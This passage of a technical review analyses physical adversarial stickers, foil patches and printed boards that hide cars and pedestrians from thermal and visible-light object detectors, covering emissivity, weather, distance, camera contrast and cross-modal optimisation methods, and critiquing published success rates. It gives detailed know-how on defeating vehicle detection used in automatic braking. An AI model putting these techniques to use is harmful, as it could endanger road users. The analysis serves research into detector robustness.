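ΔT₀ is the extra temperature at the start; ρ, c and d are the density, heat capacity and thickness of the metal; and h is the rate of heat loss per square metre for each degree of difference. For steel 0.8 millimetres thick and h = 20 (counting heat lost both to the air and by radiation), τ is about two and a half minutes. The doors and roof would therefore have settled at a temperature set by the sun and the air within ten minutes. The engine block cools much more slowly and keeps warming the bonnet from below. The test shows that the stickers work on a recently parked car in warm weather, which is easier than hiding a cold car.

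An infrared sticker is less likely to work on a car left overnight in an underground garage. The body, walls, floor and ceiling end up at nearly the same temperature, so the film looks like the paint around it to a thermal camera.

If the car is colder than its surroundings, the contrast reverses. For example, if a car with body panels at −5 °C parks in a garage with walls at 15 °C, the equation of thermal imaging gives apparent temperatures of about −1 °C for the paint and about 13 °C for the film, so stickers designed to look dark now look bright. The reversal lasts only minutes in the garage, but it can last for hours outdoors on a clear night, because the bodywork radiates heat to the sky and cools below the air temperature while the road stays warmer. The film may then look bright on the doors but dark on the roof.

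Chen and colleagues tested patches with grey values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in simulated attacks on a person detector. Patches at 0 hid 82 percent of people, and patches at 1 hid 60 percent. Patches at 0.6, close to the background's 0.7, hid only 35 percent. If the same holds for cars, a sticker with reversed contrast loses some of its effect, and one without contrast loses most of it.

### Sun, wind, water and dirt

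The real-car test covered only one kind of weather, so the estimates below rest on textbook values for paint, metal and water.

Sunlight warms a panel above the air temperature by roughly αG/h, where α is the share of sunlight the paint absorbs, G is the sunlight's intensity and h is the heat-transfer coefficient between the panel and the air. With G = 800 watts per square metre and h = 20 watts per square metre per degree, black paint (α = 0.95) gets 38 degrees warmer than the air and white paint (α = 0.3) only 12 degrees. The film has more contrast on the hotter car. One of the Mercedes was black and the other white, but Zhu and colleagues give a combined success rate, so it's unclear whether the black one was easier to hide.

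Wind carries heat away faster. If it doubles h to 40, the two figures fall to 19 and 6 degrees. Clouds block the sun and replace the cold sky with a much warmer one, since low cloud is often only a few degrees colder than the air at ground level. The film should therefore work best on a hot, dry car under a clear sky, which is roughly what the open-air car park offered.

Zhu and colleagues tested their aerogel coat in three kinds of weather, using 1,200 images for each. The coat hid its wearers in 78 percent of images in sunshine, 76 percent under cloud and 75 percent in fog. A film's performance on a parked car may vary far more with the weather, because the car lacks the steady heat that a person's body supplies. Fog also hardly affects any camera at the 3 to 7 metres they used, though the researchers attribute the fog result to thermal imaging's ability to penetrate fog. Even when fog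 cuts visibility to 200 metres, about 87 percent of visible light gets through 7 metres of air.

Rain is a bigger problem for film. Water has an emissivity of about 0.96 and absorbs thermal infrared so strongly that a layer a twentieth of a millimetre thick is practically opaque. To the camera, wet film and wet paint are both water. If drops cover a share w of both surfaces, the difference in emissivity shrinks to

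(1 − w) × (0.8 − 0.1)

With half the surface wet, half the contrast remains. With a continuous layer of water, there is none.

Dew has the same effect as rain. It forms on clear nights, when panels facing the sky cool below the dew point. These are also the nights when the roof film reflects the coldest sky, but an attacker can't count on them because of the dew.

Dirt and road dust also emit strongly, so the same formula roughly estimates their effect once the layer is thick enough. An attacker can wipe the film clean but can't protect it with ordinary clear lacquer, because lacquer emits thermal infrared much as paint does. Oxidation probably matters less, because the natural oxide layer is only a few nanometres thick, about a thousandth of the wavelengths the camera records.

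### What each panel reflects

The camera's viewing angle determines which part of the surroundings the film reflects. If a sticker is 0.8 metres up a vertical door and the camera is 1.5 metres high and 5 metres away, the line of sight slopes down to the door, reflects off the film and meets the road about 5.7 metres from the car, just behind the camera. A lower camera would pick up the reflection of a wall, another car or the sky near the horizon.

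Film on the rear of a car can reflect the vehicle behind it. If that vehicle is 8 metres away and its thermal camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a vertical sticker 0.9 metres up reflects whatever is 0.3 metres above the ground at the camera's distance. This is roughly the height of the bumper and lower grille, which a radiator may have warmed. The sticker could then show less contrast in the following car's camera than in one on a tripod.

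A roof sticker reflects the sky, but a camera at street level hardly sees the sticker. The roof of an A-Class is about 1.4 metres high. From 5 metres away, with the car-park tripod at its full height of 2 metres, the camera views the roof at an angle of about 6 degrees, so the sticker appears about a tenth of its actual length. At that angle the film reflects the sky close to the horizon, which is warmer than the sky overhead because the line of sight passes through more air. Buildings and trees may block that part of the sky completely. The strong contrast produced by the cold sky overhead is therefore mainly useful against a camera looking down from above.

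Emissivity also changes at such shallow angles. The Fresnel equations describe how much radiation a smooth surface reflects at each angle. The surface absorbs the rest, and its emissivity equals the fraction it absorbs. For a lacquer with a refractive index of 1.5, the emissivity is 0.96 when the camera faces the surface directly and still 0.91 when it views the surface from 60 degrees to the side. It falls to 0.61 at 80 degrees and 0.39 at 85 degrees. The emissivity of metals rises over most of this range. Seen almost edge-on, paint therefore reflects more and aluminium less, which reduces the contrast between them.

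The simulation ignored all these effects of direction, but the stickers still worked in the car parks. The random changes in grey value during optimisation probably helped.

### Weak spots in the simulated sweep

Zhu and colleagues also broke down the simulated results by distance, pitch angle and horizontal angle, each time averaging over the other two. At most angles and distances the success rate was above 80 percent.

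The rate dipped at a distance of 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees. The researchers think the detector is more robust there because of the distribution of its training images. The two angles probably mean the front and rear of the car. If so, the explanation is plausible for them, because the training images come from streets and highways, where a vehicle-mounted camera mostly sees cars from behind or head-on. The stickers on the doors are also less visible from the front and rear. The dip at 2 metres is harder to explain, and the researchers don't report one at 1 metre.

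If this reading of the angles is right, the stickers were weakest from behind, where detection matters most for automatic braking because that is the view of a car ahead in the same lane. The aerogel coat, by contrast, was weakest from the side, where there were fewer aerogel squares. Both attacks were weaker where less of the pattern was visible to the camera, but they still worked. The coat's success rate stayed above 77 percent from every angle.

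Averages can hide combinations where the sticker works poorly. The rate for 180 degrees, for example, includes views from straight overhead, where a good result could offset a poor one at street level. A map of the success rate for each combination would show whether the detector always finds the car from some directions.

The car-park test can't confirm the results from steep angles. A camera 2 metres high and 3 metres away looks down on the middle of the car at about 23 degrees, and the angle gets smaller with distance. Unless the camera was very close, the real-car test didn't cover any of the eleven simulated pitch angles from 30 to 90 degrees. The turntable test did include steep angles, but the model cars were probably indoors, not under a cold sky. A drone looking down on a full-size car would see the roof and bonnet film at its most reflective, and nobody appears to have tested these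 stickers that way.

### From 8 metres to a stopping distance

The camera's resolution limits how far away it can still record a sticker's shape. For a flat sticker facing the camera, the width in pixels is

p = N s / (2 d tan(θ/2))

A sticker spans about Ns / (2d tan(θ/2)) pixels, where N is the number of pixels across the image, s is the sticker's width, d is its distance from the camera and θ is the horizontal field of view. Teledyne FLIR lists 640 pixels and 45 degrees for the camera behind its public street images. At those settings, a sticker half a metre wide spans 48 pixels at 8 metres and about 10 at 40 metres. A notch 5 centimetres deep shrinks from about 5 pixels to 1 over the same range, so little of a finely computed outline is left at 40 metres.

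Drivers and braking systems need to find a car at these longer distances. The AA's *Stopping Distances* lists the official British figures for a dry road:

| Speed | Braking distance | Stopping distance with reaction time | Width of a 0.5 m sticker at the stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 6 m | 12 m | 32 pixels |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 14 m | 23 m | 17 pixels |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 24 m | 36 m | 11 pixels |
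| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 38 m | 53 m | 7 pixels |
| 70 mph (113 km/h) | 75 m | 96 m | 4 pixels |

The official stopping distances are based on a driver reaction time of 0.67 seconds. *New figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances*, a statement from the road safety charity Brake, cites a Transport Research Laboratory estimate of 1.5 seconds. The longer reaction time adds 11 metres to the stopping distance at 30 mph and 25 metres at 70 mph.

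An automatic system reacts faster than a person, so the braking distance is the fairer comparison. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and a car can brake to a stop within 8 metres from about 23 mph (37 km/h). If a sticker worked only within 8 metres, a faster car would already have detected the vehicle ahead and started braking. At 50 mph the braking distance is 38 metres, so the sticker would have to keep working at that distance and beyond to cause a crash.

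The simulated sweep stops at 8 metres. For the real cars, Zhu and colleagues combined frames from various distances into one success rate.

Distances in the simulation may not match real distances either. At 1 metre, a 45-degree lens covers a width of only 0.83 metres, less than half the width of the car. Yet Faster R-CNN missed only 2 percent of the rendered cars without stickers, even though an eighth of those views were from 1 metre. The simulated camera must have shown more of the car than this lens would, so 8 metres in the simulation may correspond to a longer distance on the street.

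Attacks on people give mixed evidence about longer distances. The aerogel coat succeeded in over 78 percent of images from 3 to 8 metres but weakened quickly beyond that. In indoor tests, the success rate of Chen and colleagues' patch of aluminium foil and insulating tape fell from 98 percent at 2 metres to 90 percent at 8. Yong and colleagues' Fourier-shaped patch, however, worked best at 35 to 45 metres.

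As distance increases, the sticker gets blurrier and the detector has fewer details of the target to recognise. Which matters more depends on the size of the pattern. If a car sticker fails when its whole width covers as few pixels as one of the coat's 6-centimetre squares does at 8 metres, a half-metre sticker should work up to about 67 metres. If it fails when its 5-centimetre notches become that small, the limit is about 7 metres. The true range could be anywhere between these figures, so only a road test can determine it. The test also needs a car without stickers at every distance, because detectors miss distant cars more often anyway.

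### Automatic contrast

The same temperature can appear as different grey levels in a thermal camera's images. According to *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), automotive thermal cameras typically record raw images with 14 or 16 bits per pixel, or up to 65,536 levels. Software usually converts these to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and how it assigns those levels depends on everything in the picture.

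In the simplest conversion, the coldest point in the scene becomes black, the warmest becomes white, and temperatures in between become proportional shades of grey. If the scene spans 20 degrees and the film appears 7 degrees colder than the paint, the two are 89 grey levels apart. If an object 100 degrees hotter than the previous warmest point enters the scene, the same 7 degrees amount to only 15 levels. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes this effect in video, where the camera lowers its gain and the image darkens when hot objects enter the view.

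Many cameras use a more elaborate method called plateau equalisation. The software counts how many pixels have each raw value, caps the peaks in that count at a limit (the plateau) and redistributes the excess over the rest of the range. This preserves detail when most of the scene is at similar temperatures. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that when temperatures vary widely, no peak reaches the limit, so the conversion becomes nearly linear and a hot source reduces contrast in the rest of the image.

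One attack used an ordinary heat lamp to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors without attaching anything to them. On the FLIR street images, the mean average precision for pedestrians dropped by up to 50 percent. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed the pedestrian in up to 100 percent of cases. A hot exhaust or a lamp in the picture could therefore weaken a sticker's contrast and also make the car harder to detect.

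Automatic adjustment can also make a weak sticker more visible. In a cool garage where the scene spans only 5 degrees, a contrast of 1 degree becomes 51 grey levels under the simple conversion. So as long as some temperature difference remains, the stickers may stay visible in places where they would almost disappear without the adjustment.

Teledyne FLIR supplies its dataset both as 8-bit images with automatic adjustment and as 14-bit images without it. Researchers could similarly record the raw values from a stickered car once, then apply several kinds of adjustment to them. This would separate the effect of the film from that of the camera's software, whereas a success rate from a single camera model combines the two.

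### Fields, cities and a patch that changes its pattern

The background can matter even when the sticker has plenty of contrast. Chen and colleagues fixed static patches of foil and tape to people and used YOLOv5 to look for them. They also computed two patterns for particular surroundings. The success rates were:

| Pattern | Indoors | Field | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% |
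| Made for fields | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Made for cities | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to background texture. Leaves and grass fill the image with fine detail, while buildings give it long edges and right angles, and the patch has to disturb the detector's response to the person against that background. Foil in a city may also lose contrast by mirroring warm walls, but this can't explain the whole drop to 53 percent, because the city pattern used the same materials and still reached 80 percent there.

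The background made almost no difference to the aerogel coat. Zhu and colleagues measured success rates of 76 percent on city roads, 77 percent on hillsides and 75 percent by rivers. One likely reason is the confidence threshold, which was 0.7 for the coat and 0.3 for the foil patches. At 0.7, a moderate fall in the detector's confidence is enough in any surroundings, whereas at 0.3 the pattern has to lower it much further. The car stickers' threshold of 0.6 is closer to the coat's, but they were tested only in two car parks, so their sensitivity to the background is unknown.

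No single static pattern did best everywhere, so Chen and colleagues built a panel that can switch between patterns. It is a six-by-four grid of electrochromic cells, which here means that a voltage changes each cell's emissivity. Going from −2.5 to +2.5 volts changes the emissivity by 0.32 but not the cell's actual temperature. In the thermal image, the dark and bright cells appear 2 to 3 degrees apart.

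The panel did worse than the foil. With the field pattern, it hid people in 82.35 percent of cases in fields and 41.67 percent in cities. With the city pattern, the rates were 68.63 percent in fields and 56.25 percent in cities. The paper's abstract lists a rate of up to 91.55 percent for dynamic patches, but the panel's best rate in these tests was 82.35 percent. The abstract's figure is close to the foil's best result in fields.

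The panel's smaller change in emissivity is probably the main reason. Aluminium and car paint differ in emissivity by about 0.7, more than twice the panel's change. The panel also has half as many cells as the eight-by-six foil patterns, and in simulation the coarser grid alone caused a drop of 7 percentage points.

Choosing the right pattern for each place gives an average rate of 69 percent across fields and cities, compared with 62 percent for keeping either pattern on all the time. Even this 7-point gain is uncertain, because the test appears to have been very small. The four rates match whole numbers of images out of 51 in fields and 48 in cities. With 48 independent images, a rate of 56 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points.

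On a car, a switchable panel could turn a bright cell dark again when the surroundings become warmer than the bodywork, but it would still fail on a car parked in a garage overnight.

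## Can one sticker fool a visible and a thermal camera at once?

A sticker that hides a car from an ordinary camera may not hide it from a thermal camera mounted beside the first. Fooling both requires a cross-modal attack, which works on visible and thermal images at once. Researchers have tried at least three cross-modal patches on physical vehicles and report high success rates, but the tests were small or were reported in too little detail to check those rates. The best physical evidence comes from tests on clothing.

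### Why a pattern for one camera fails on the other

A printed pattern barely shows in a thermal image unless its colours differ in temperature. Aluminium film shows in ordinary photographs, but only as a few silver shapes whose outlines a computer optimised to fool a thermal detector. A visible-light detector can still use the car's colours, windows and lights to detect it.

*CDUPatch* optimises a printed patch using a learned model that predicts how each printed colour will appear in thermal images. Without the model, the patch hid 41 percent of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible images but only 21 percent in thermal ones. With it, the patch hid 69 percent in visible images and 74 percent in thermal ones.

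The rise from 41 to 69 percent in visible images is odd. Making a patch work on a second camera as well limits the choice of colours, so its visible success rate should stay the same or fall. The two versions may have differed in some other way, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the model. The lower rate on the thermal camera is still expected from the physics.

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, ran a similar comparison on COMO, a detector that combines visible and thermal images. A patch optimised without a colour-to-thermal model hid 32 percent of vehicles, while one optimised with it hid 53 percent. Attacking mainly one image therefore had some effect on the combined detector, but less than attacking both.

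### How to count success on two cameras

In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways a system can combine a visible and a thermal camera. An early-fusion detector merges the two images before it analyses them. A mid-fusion detector merges features, the intermediate patterns that the network computes from each image. A late-fusion detector merges the finished boxes and scores. In the fourth arrangement, two detectors work independently.

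With separate detectors, an attacker usually has to fool both at the same moment. If the attack succeeds on one camera in a share a of cases and on the other in a share b, the share j in which both fail lies between two limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b)

*CDUPatch* reports success rates of 69 and 74 percent for the two cameras, so the rate at which the sticker fools both at once could be anywhere from 43 to 69 percent. If the failures were independent, it would be 51 percent. Separate success rates for each camera can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is against a system that sounds an alarm when either detector finds the car. If the system requires both detectors to agree, the attacker only has to fool one.

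### One outline for both cameras

Both cameras can record a patch's outline if the patch contrasts with the surface behind it in both images. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) cut their patches from aerogel, which is white in visible light and usually dark in a thermal image. This is the spline patch that did poorly in the comparison with the Mercedes stickers.

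Each stretch of the spline depends only on its two end points and the next point on either side, so moving one point changes only the nearby part of the outline. Each point must stay within its own wedge of a circle, outside a small inner circle and inside the target. These limits keep the outline from crossing itself or collapsing into a narrow strip.

The attack needs only the detectors' confidence scores. It uses differential evolution, a search that keeps a group of candidate outlines and makes new ones from the differences between them:

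S_new = S_c + 0.6 (S_a − S_b)

S_a, S_b and S_c are three outlines picked at random from the group, each written as a list of coordinates. The search takes large steps while the outlines differ widely and smaller ones as they become more alike. A new outline replaces an old one only if it scores better. Wei and colleagues used 30 candidates and up to 200 rounds.

To score an outline, the program first measures its progress on each camera:

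d = (f₀ − f) / (f₀ − threshold)

Here f₀ is the detector's confidence without the patch and f is its confidence with it. The value of d is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the confidence has fallen to the threshold. The final score is exp(2 × min(d_vis, d_ir)), so it depends only on the camera against which the attack works less well.

Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and both detectors start with a confidence of 0.9. One outline lowers the visible detector's confidence to 0.1 and the thermal detector's to 0.8, giving progress values of 2 and 0.25. Another lowers both to 0.48, giving 1.05 for each. Adding the values ranks the first outline higher (2.25 against 2.10), although the thermal detector still finds the target. The second outline fools both detectors, and it ranks higher if the score is the minimum of the two values.

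In simulated attacks on two YOLOv3 detectors, one for each camera, Wei and colleagues hid 73 percent of pedestrians from both detectors using the minimum, compared with 51 percent using the sum. Letting the search move the patches as well raised the rate to 83 percent. When they replaced the computed outlines with circles, squares, rectangles or triangles in the same places, the best result was 15 percent.

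The success rate dropped sharply when Wei and colleagues raised the factor in the score's exponent from 2 to 3. The exponential should make no difference, because the published search procedure uses only which of two outlines scores higher, and the exponential never changes that. Chance probably affects each run of the search considerably, so small differences between versions of the method may mean little.

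The vehicle test used footage of a patched vehicle, filmed from 1 to 5 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side, with 200 frames per distance. The attack succeeded in 96.5 percent of frames at 1 metre and 83.5 percent at 5 metres. It succeeded in 93.5 percent from straight ahead and about 81 percent from 30 degrees. The same method did worse on people, succeeding 73.5 percent of the time from the front and 46.5 percent from 30 degrees.

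These distances suggest a model vehicle, since most of a real car would not fit in the picture from 1 metre away. Wei and colleagues report no vehicle test with an aerogel patch of another shape, so the results don't show how much its shape contributed.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues later retested the patch on people, filming from all directions at 2 to 15 metres. Separate YOLOv11 detectors missed volunteers holding it in 21 percent of visible and 22 percent of thermal images, compared with 9 and 12 percent for people in ordinary clothes. Three fused detectors missed 28 to 33 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for ordinary clothes. The test was much harder than the original because a flat patch is hidden from a camera behind the person. Most cars on a street would also be visible from several sides.

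Another weakness of a white patch is that it has little contrast in visible light on a white car. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, regarded plain white as too weak and added a colour pattern. Their method, TOUAP, first uses a particle swarm to search for an eight-cornered outline that fools the thermal detector. It then fixes that outline and uses a particle swarm again to search for colours in an 18 by 18 grid that fool the visible-light detector.

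This order makes sense because the thermal camera picks up little except the outline, while the grid gives the visible attack up to 324 colours to adjust. But the second search can't correct an outline that works poorly against the visible detector.

Hu and Shi made the patch by cutting out a printed poster and fixing cold packs to the back. The materials cost less than 5 US dollars. The packs stay at 24 °C for up to four hours, and because paper is thin, the front of the poster should become nearly as cold as the packs. In a thermal image, the patch looks dark on a warm car but would hardly show on one whose panels are also at 24 °C.

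In simulation, TOUAP fooled two YOLOv3 detectors at the same time in 98 percent of cases. A single-colour patch reached 90 percent, so the colour pattern added relatively little. The full patch reached only 50 percent against DETR, a transformer-based detector.

In the physical vehicle test, the thermal detector missed the vehicle every time at all five angles between −30 and 30 degrees. The visible-light detector missed it every time within 15 degrees of the front, but only 50 percent of the time at −30 degrees and 81.8 percent at 30 degrees. Overall, Hu and Shi report that the thermal detector missed the vehicle in 100 percent of images and the visible-light detector in 87.5 percent. If the two cameras recorded the same moments, both detectors missed the vehicle together 87.5 percent of the time, because the thermal detector never found it.

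The test was probably very small, since 9 misses in 11 images would give a rate of 81.8 percent. The patch also may not have caused every miss, because the visible detector had an average precision of only 82 percent on ordinary test images and there is no published miss rate for the same vehicle without the patch. The printed formula for the success rate is inverted, presumably by misprint, and would give a perfect attack 0 percent.

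Both outline methods fit the patch to an individual scene. When *CDUPatch* tested them on drone images, YOLOv5 missed 42 percent of vehicles with the spline patch and 28 percent with TOUAP, far below the rates the methods' designers reported.

### Colours that heat up in the sun

A printed pattern can show up in a thermal image if the sun heats its colours to different temperatures. *CDUPatch* uses this effect to make one pattern for many vehicles and scenes. The team printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with visible and thermal cameras at the same time. They then trained a small neural network on these image pairs to predict each point's thermal grey value from its red, green and blue values.

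The network is differentiable, so the program can adjust the colours for both cameras together. In simplified form, the gradient for a colour p is

∂L/∂p = ∂L_vis/∂p + ∂L_ir/∂q × ∂q/∂p

where L_vis and L_ir are the losses for the visible and thermal images, and q is the grey value that the network predicts for p. The first term measures how the colour affects the visible detector directly. The second measures how it affects the thermal detector by changing the patch's temperature.

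The attacker can't choose the colour and the thermal grey independently, but several colours may heat up equally, so the attacker has some choice of hue. The predictions also depend on the ink. About half of the sun's energy arrives as near infrared, which people can't see, so two inks that look the same red may reach different temperatures. Someone using another printer would need to photograph new test boards.

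The paper describes the heating with this formula:

T = (αG / (εσ) + T_ambient⁴)^(1/4)

T is the surface temperature in kelvin, T_ambient is the temperature of the surroundings, α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the intensity of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The formula assumes that the surface radiates away all the solar energy it absorbs.

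That makes the surface much too hot. With G = 800 watts per square metre, ε = 0.9 and surroundings at 298 kelvin (25 °C), a black surface with α = 0.9 would reach 385 kelvin, or 112 °C. A white one with α = 0.2 would reach 324 kelvin, or 51 °C. On a real board, the air also carries heat away:

αG = εσ(T⁴ − T_ambient⁴) + h(T − T_ambient)

where h is the heat lost to the air per square metre for each degree of difference. With h = 15, a reasonable value for a light breeze, the black surface reaches about 332 kelvin (59 °C) and the white one 306 kelvin (33 °C). The difference between them falls from 61 to 26 degrees.

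A contrast of 26 degrees is still plenty for a thermal camera. The mistake also has little effect on the method, because the network learned its grey values from photographs of real boards, not the formula. Its predictions look close to the researchers' published thermal images of printed patches.

The foam board is important because it keeps the thermal pattern sharp. A pattern printed on thin film and stuck to a steel roof would blur by about 6 centimetres in the earlier example, as heat spread through the metal. Foam conducts heat so poorly that the same calculation gives a blur of about 3 millimetres for a board 5 millimetres thick. The thermal pattern can therefore be much finer, but the attacker has to put a large board on the car instead of an inconspicuous sticker.

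The researchers argue that the thermal pattern is consistently observable because solar radiation is present in both sunny and cloudy weather. But the pattern's strength varies widely, and under heavy cloud (G = 100), black and white differ by only about 3 degrees. The camera's automatic contrast may make up for some of this, but the network's fixed grey values don't account for changes in sunlight.

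At night G is zero, so the formula gives every colour the same temperature. A light foam board stores little heat, so its colours would reach nearly the same temperature soon after the sun stopped shining on it. The thermal camera would then record a plain square, perhaps colder than the roof around it because the foam blocks heat from below. Even by day, single-colour boards hid only 5 to 11 percent of vehicles from the thermal detector. The visible camera might still record the colours under street lamps, but the thermal image would no longer contain the pattern.

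The simulated tests include scenes outside this limit. One of the image collections, LLVIP, has 24 night scenes and 2 day scenes, according to Hu and Shi. On LLVIP, *CDUPatch* achieved 73 percent against YOLOv5, more than on any of the other three collections. In most of those pictures, the program must have pasted a sun-warmed pattern into a night scene.

For the physical tests, the researchers put boards 1.2 metres wide on car roofs and filmed them from drones with both cameras. They report that three patterns worked from all sides and from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres, but only up to an angle of 50 or 60 degrees between the board and the camera. They found that boards had to be at least 80 or 90 centimetres wide. They don't give the success rates behind these limits, so it isn't clear how often a pattern had to work at a given distance to count as effective.

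The researchers compared the optimised pattern with plain boards in what they describe as a real-world test, and report success rates for the pattern of 71.5 percent in visible images and 75.6 percent in thermal images. Both numbers also appear among the simulated results for YOLOv5, so they may not come from the drone videos. The published pictures show both detectors missing cars with the boards, but a success rate can't be worked out from them.

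Lowering the detector's confidence threshold weakened the simulated attack less than it weakens some infrared patches. On the researchers' own drone images, the success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 76 to 64 percent when they lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3. In simulation, the patterns also succeeded 45 to 57 percent of the time against detectors they were not made for.

The researchers describe their target as a dual-modal detector, but they report success separately for each camera and don't describe any step that combines the images. The results are therefore best read as attacks on two separate detectors. The boards are suited only to cameras that look down on the car, because a street-level camera captures little of the roof.

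### Materials chosen for both colour and emissivity

An attacker can combine materials with different emissivities to make a pattern whose thermal contrast doesn't depend on sunlight. Huang and colleagues do this in MEC-Patch, the dartboard patch. They use a search to select the material for each section from a library of 26, each with a visible colour and an emissivity. Red anodised aluminium has an emissivity of 0.25 and red ceramic about 0.85, so two red sections can look similar in an ordinary camera's image but quite different in a thermal image.

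The choice of colours is more limited than this example suggests. Anodising covers aluminium with an oxide layer, and a thicker layer raises the emissivity. The library offers silver, red, green and gold at an emissivity of 0.25, but only blue at 0.40. Huang and colleagues also describe dark-coated aluminium that stays "cold" in the thermal image, with an emissivity of 0.15 or 0.25, but their table has no such material. It lists black anodised aluminium at 0.55 and the deep black version at 0.82, which would look much more like ceramic in the thermal image.

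The genetic algorithm works with 60 patches over 80 generations, then selects the one with the strongest attack. The other two goals, making the patch inconspicuous and keeping it small, therefore influence the search but not the final choice, except that the patch may cover no more than 30 percent of the vehicle's bounding box.

In simulation, the patch hid 77.7 percent of vehicles from YOLOv5 on DroneVehicle, a collection of paired drone images. Across the mixed simulated scenes, it hid 53.5 to 59.0 percent, depending on which of five detectors was used. In those scenes, the spline patch hid 15 to 21 percent, and random patches hid about 1 percent.

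The comparison on DroneVehicle is less informative. The figures for the older patches match those in *CDUPatch* to the decimal, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attacks again. If the detectors or test images differed, that could explain part of the gap between 77.7 percent for their patch and 66.7 percent for the colour-driven one.

It is also unclear what the 77.7 percent measures. A separate experiment with YOLOv5 gives 64.2 percent for visible images and 76.8 percent for thermal images. If these come from the same vehicles, the share hidden from both cameras can't exceed 64.2 percent. Huang and colleagues write about disrupting the fusion of the two images, but they describe no fusion step. Their loss adds a visible part and a thermal part, and their targets are ordinary detectors such as YOLO.

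Their assumption that a vehicle's own emission outweighs its reflections holds for ceramic but not for shiny metal. A surface emits more than it reflects only if

ε T⁴ > (1 − ε) Tₛ⁴

where T is its temperature and Tₛ that of the surroundings. At an emissivity of 0.5, the surface only has to be warmer than its surroundings. But at 0.15, T has to be 1.54 times Tₛ. In surroundings at 290 kelvin, that means a surface at 447 kelvin, or 174 °C.

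Whether the contrast between materials survives a change in the weather depends on the temperature difference between the car and its surroundings. For materials with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.90, the equation of thermal imaging gives:

| Car | Surroundings | How much less radiation leaves the low-emissivity material |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 290 K | 10% |
| 270 K | 260 K | 11% |
| 290 K | 288 K | 2% |
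| 290 K | 290 K | 0% |

The contrast hardly changes when the car and its surroundings both cool by 30 degrees, but it nearly disappears when the temperature difference between them shrinks to 2 degrees. Huang and colleagues expect stable contrast from −20 to 50 °C on the grounds that emissivity hardly varies over that range. Stable emissivity isn't enough, however, when the car is at the same temperature as its surroundings.

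Their supplement has no physical test either. It adds the algorithm, the table of materials, tests of patch size and confidence threshold, and more simulated images. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturing tolerances could alter a fine dartboard pattern, but they expect small errors not to matter.

The clothing by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues is a better test of mixed materials. Each 25-millimetre square of a shirt and trousers consists of either printed fabric or aluminium film:

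X = p [printed colour, body heat] + (1 − p) [film colour, film heat]

X is what the two cameras record at that square, and p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The materials lie side by side, so the film doesn't cover the printing. An earlier design covered the pattern with a transparent low-emissivity film, which reduced the light passing through by 30 percent.

The choice of material is discrete and the colours are continuous, which makes the two hard to optimise together. At each step, the program picks a new random 70 percent of the squares, fixes their material and adjusts their colours. In the remaining squares, it fixes the colours and lets the material variable p take values between 0 and 1, so that p has a gradient. In simulation, this method raised the success rate against separate YOLOv11 detectors from under 50 percent to about 99 percent on each camera.

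For the physical test, five volunteers wore different kinds of clothing indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The researchers extracted 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images from 116 videos. These are the shares of people each detector missed:

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
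| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern used the same materials and had almost no effect, so the computed arrangement produced nearly all of the improvement. However, the reported average of 71 percent includes the two detectors' results separately. The share of people hidden from both at once could be from 26 to 61 percent, and would be 39 percent if the two detectors failed independently.

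Printed vinyl with pieces of aluminium film beside it could give a car a similar pattern. The vinyl would have nearly the same emissivity as the paint it covers. But the thermal part of the pattern would vanish once the car cooled to the temperature of its surroundings.

### Attacks on detectors that fuse the images

Zhu, Ming and colleagues tested several of the vehicle patches in simulation on C2Former and COMO, two detectors that merge features from both images. They computed each patch on COMO and also tried it on YOLOv8. The success rates on DroneVehicle were:

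| Patch | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline outline | 51% | 41% | 39% |
| TOUAP | 34% | 49% | 48% |
| CDUPatch | 52% | 57% | 55% |
| Warming and cooling pastes, adapted | 47% | 59% | 63% |

The purpose-built patches therefore had a substantial effect on fused detectors, although they failed to hide roughly half of the vehicles. The pastes did at least as well on these two detectors. They come from an attack on thermal cameras alone, but Zhu, Ming and colleagues had adapted it to work on both cameras by running its patches through a colour-to-thermal model.

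The paper's own method, CamoShift, reached 64 percent on COMO and 87 percent on C2Former, but a sticker can't reproduce its main step. CamoShift cuts the vehicle out of the thermal image, fills the hole with artificial background and pastes the vehicle up to 48 pixels away, depending on the vehicle's size. The vehicle then appears in different places in the visible and thermal images.

The researchers say the shift models the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at slightly different times. Such mismatches do occur, but an attacker with a patch cannot control them. Without the shift, their camouflaged patch hid 44 percent of vehicles from COMO, which is a fairer estimate of what the patch itself could do. A less camouflaged version hid 53 percent.

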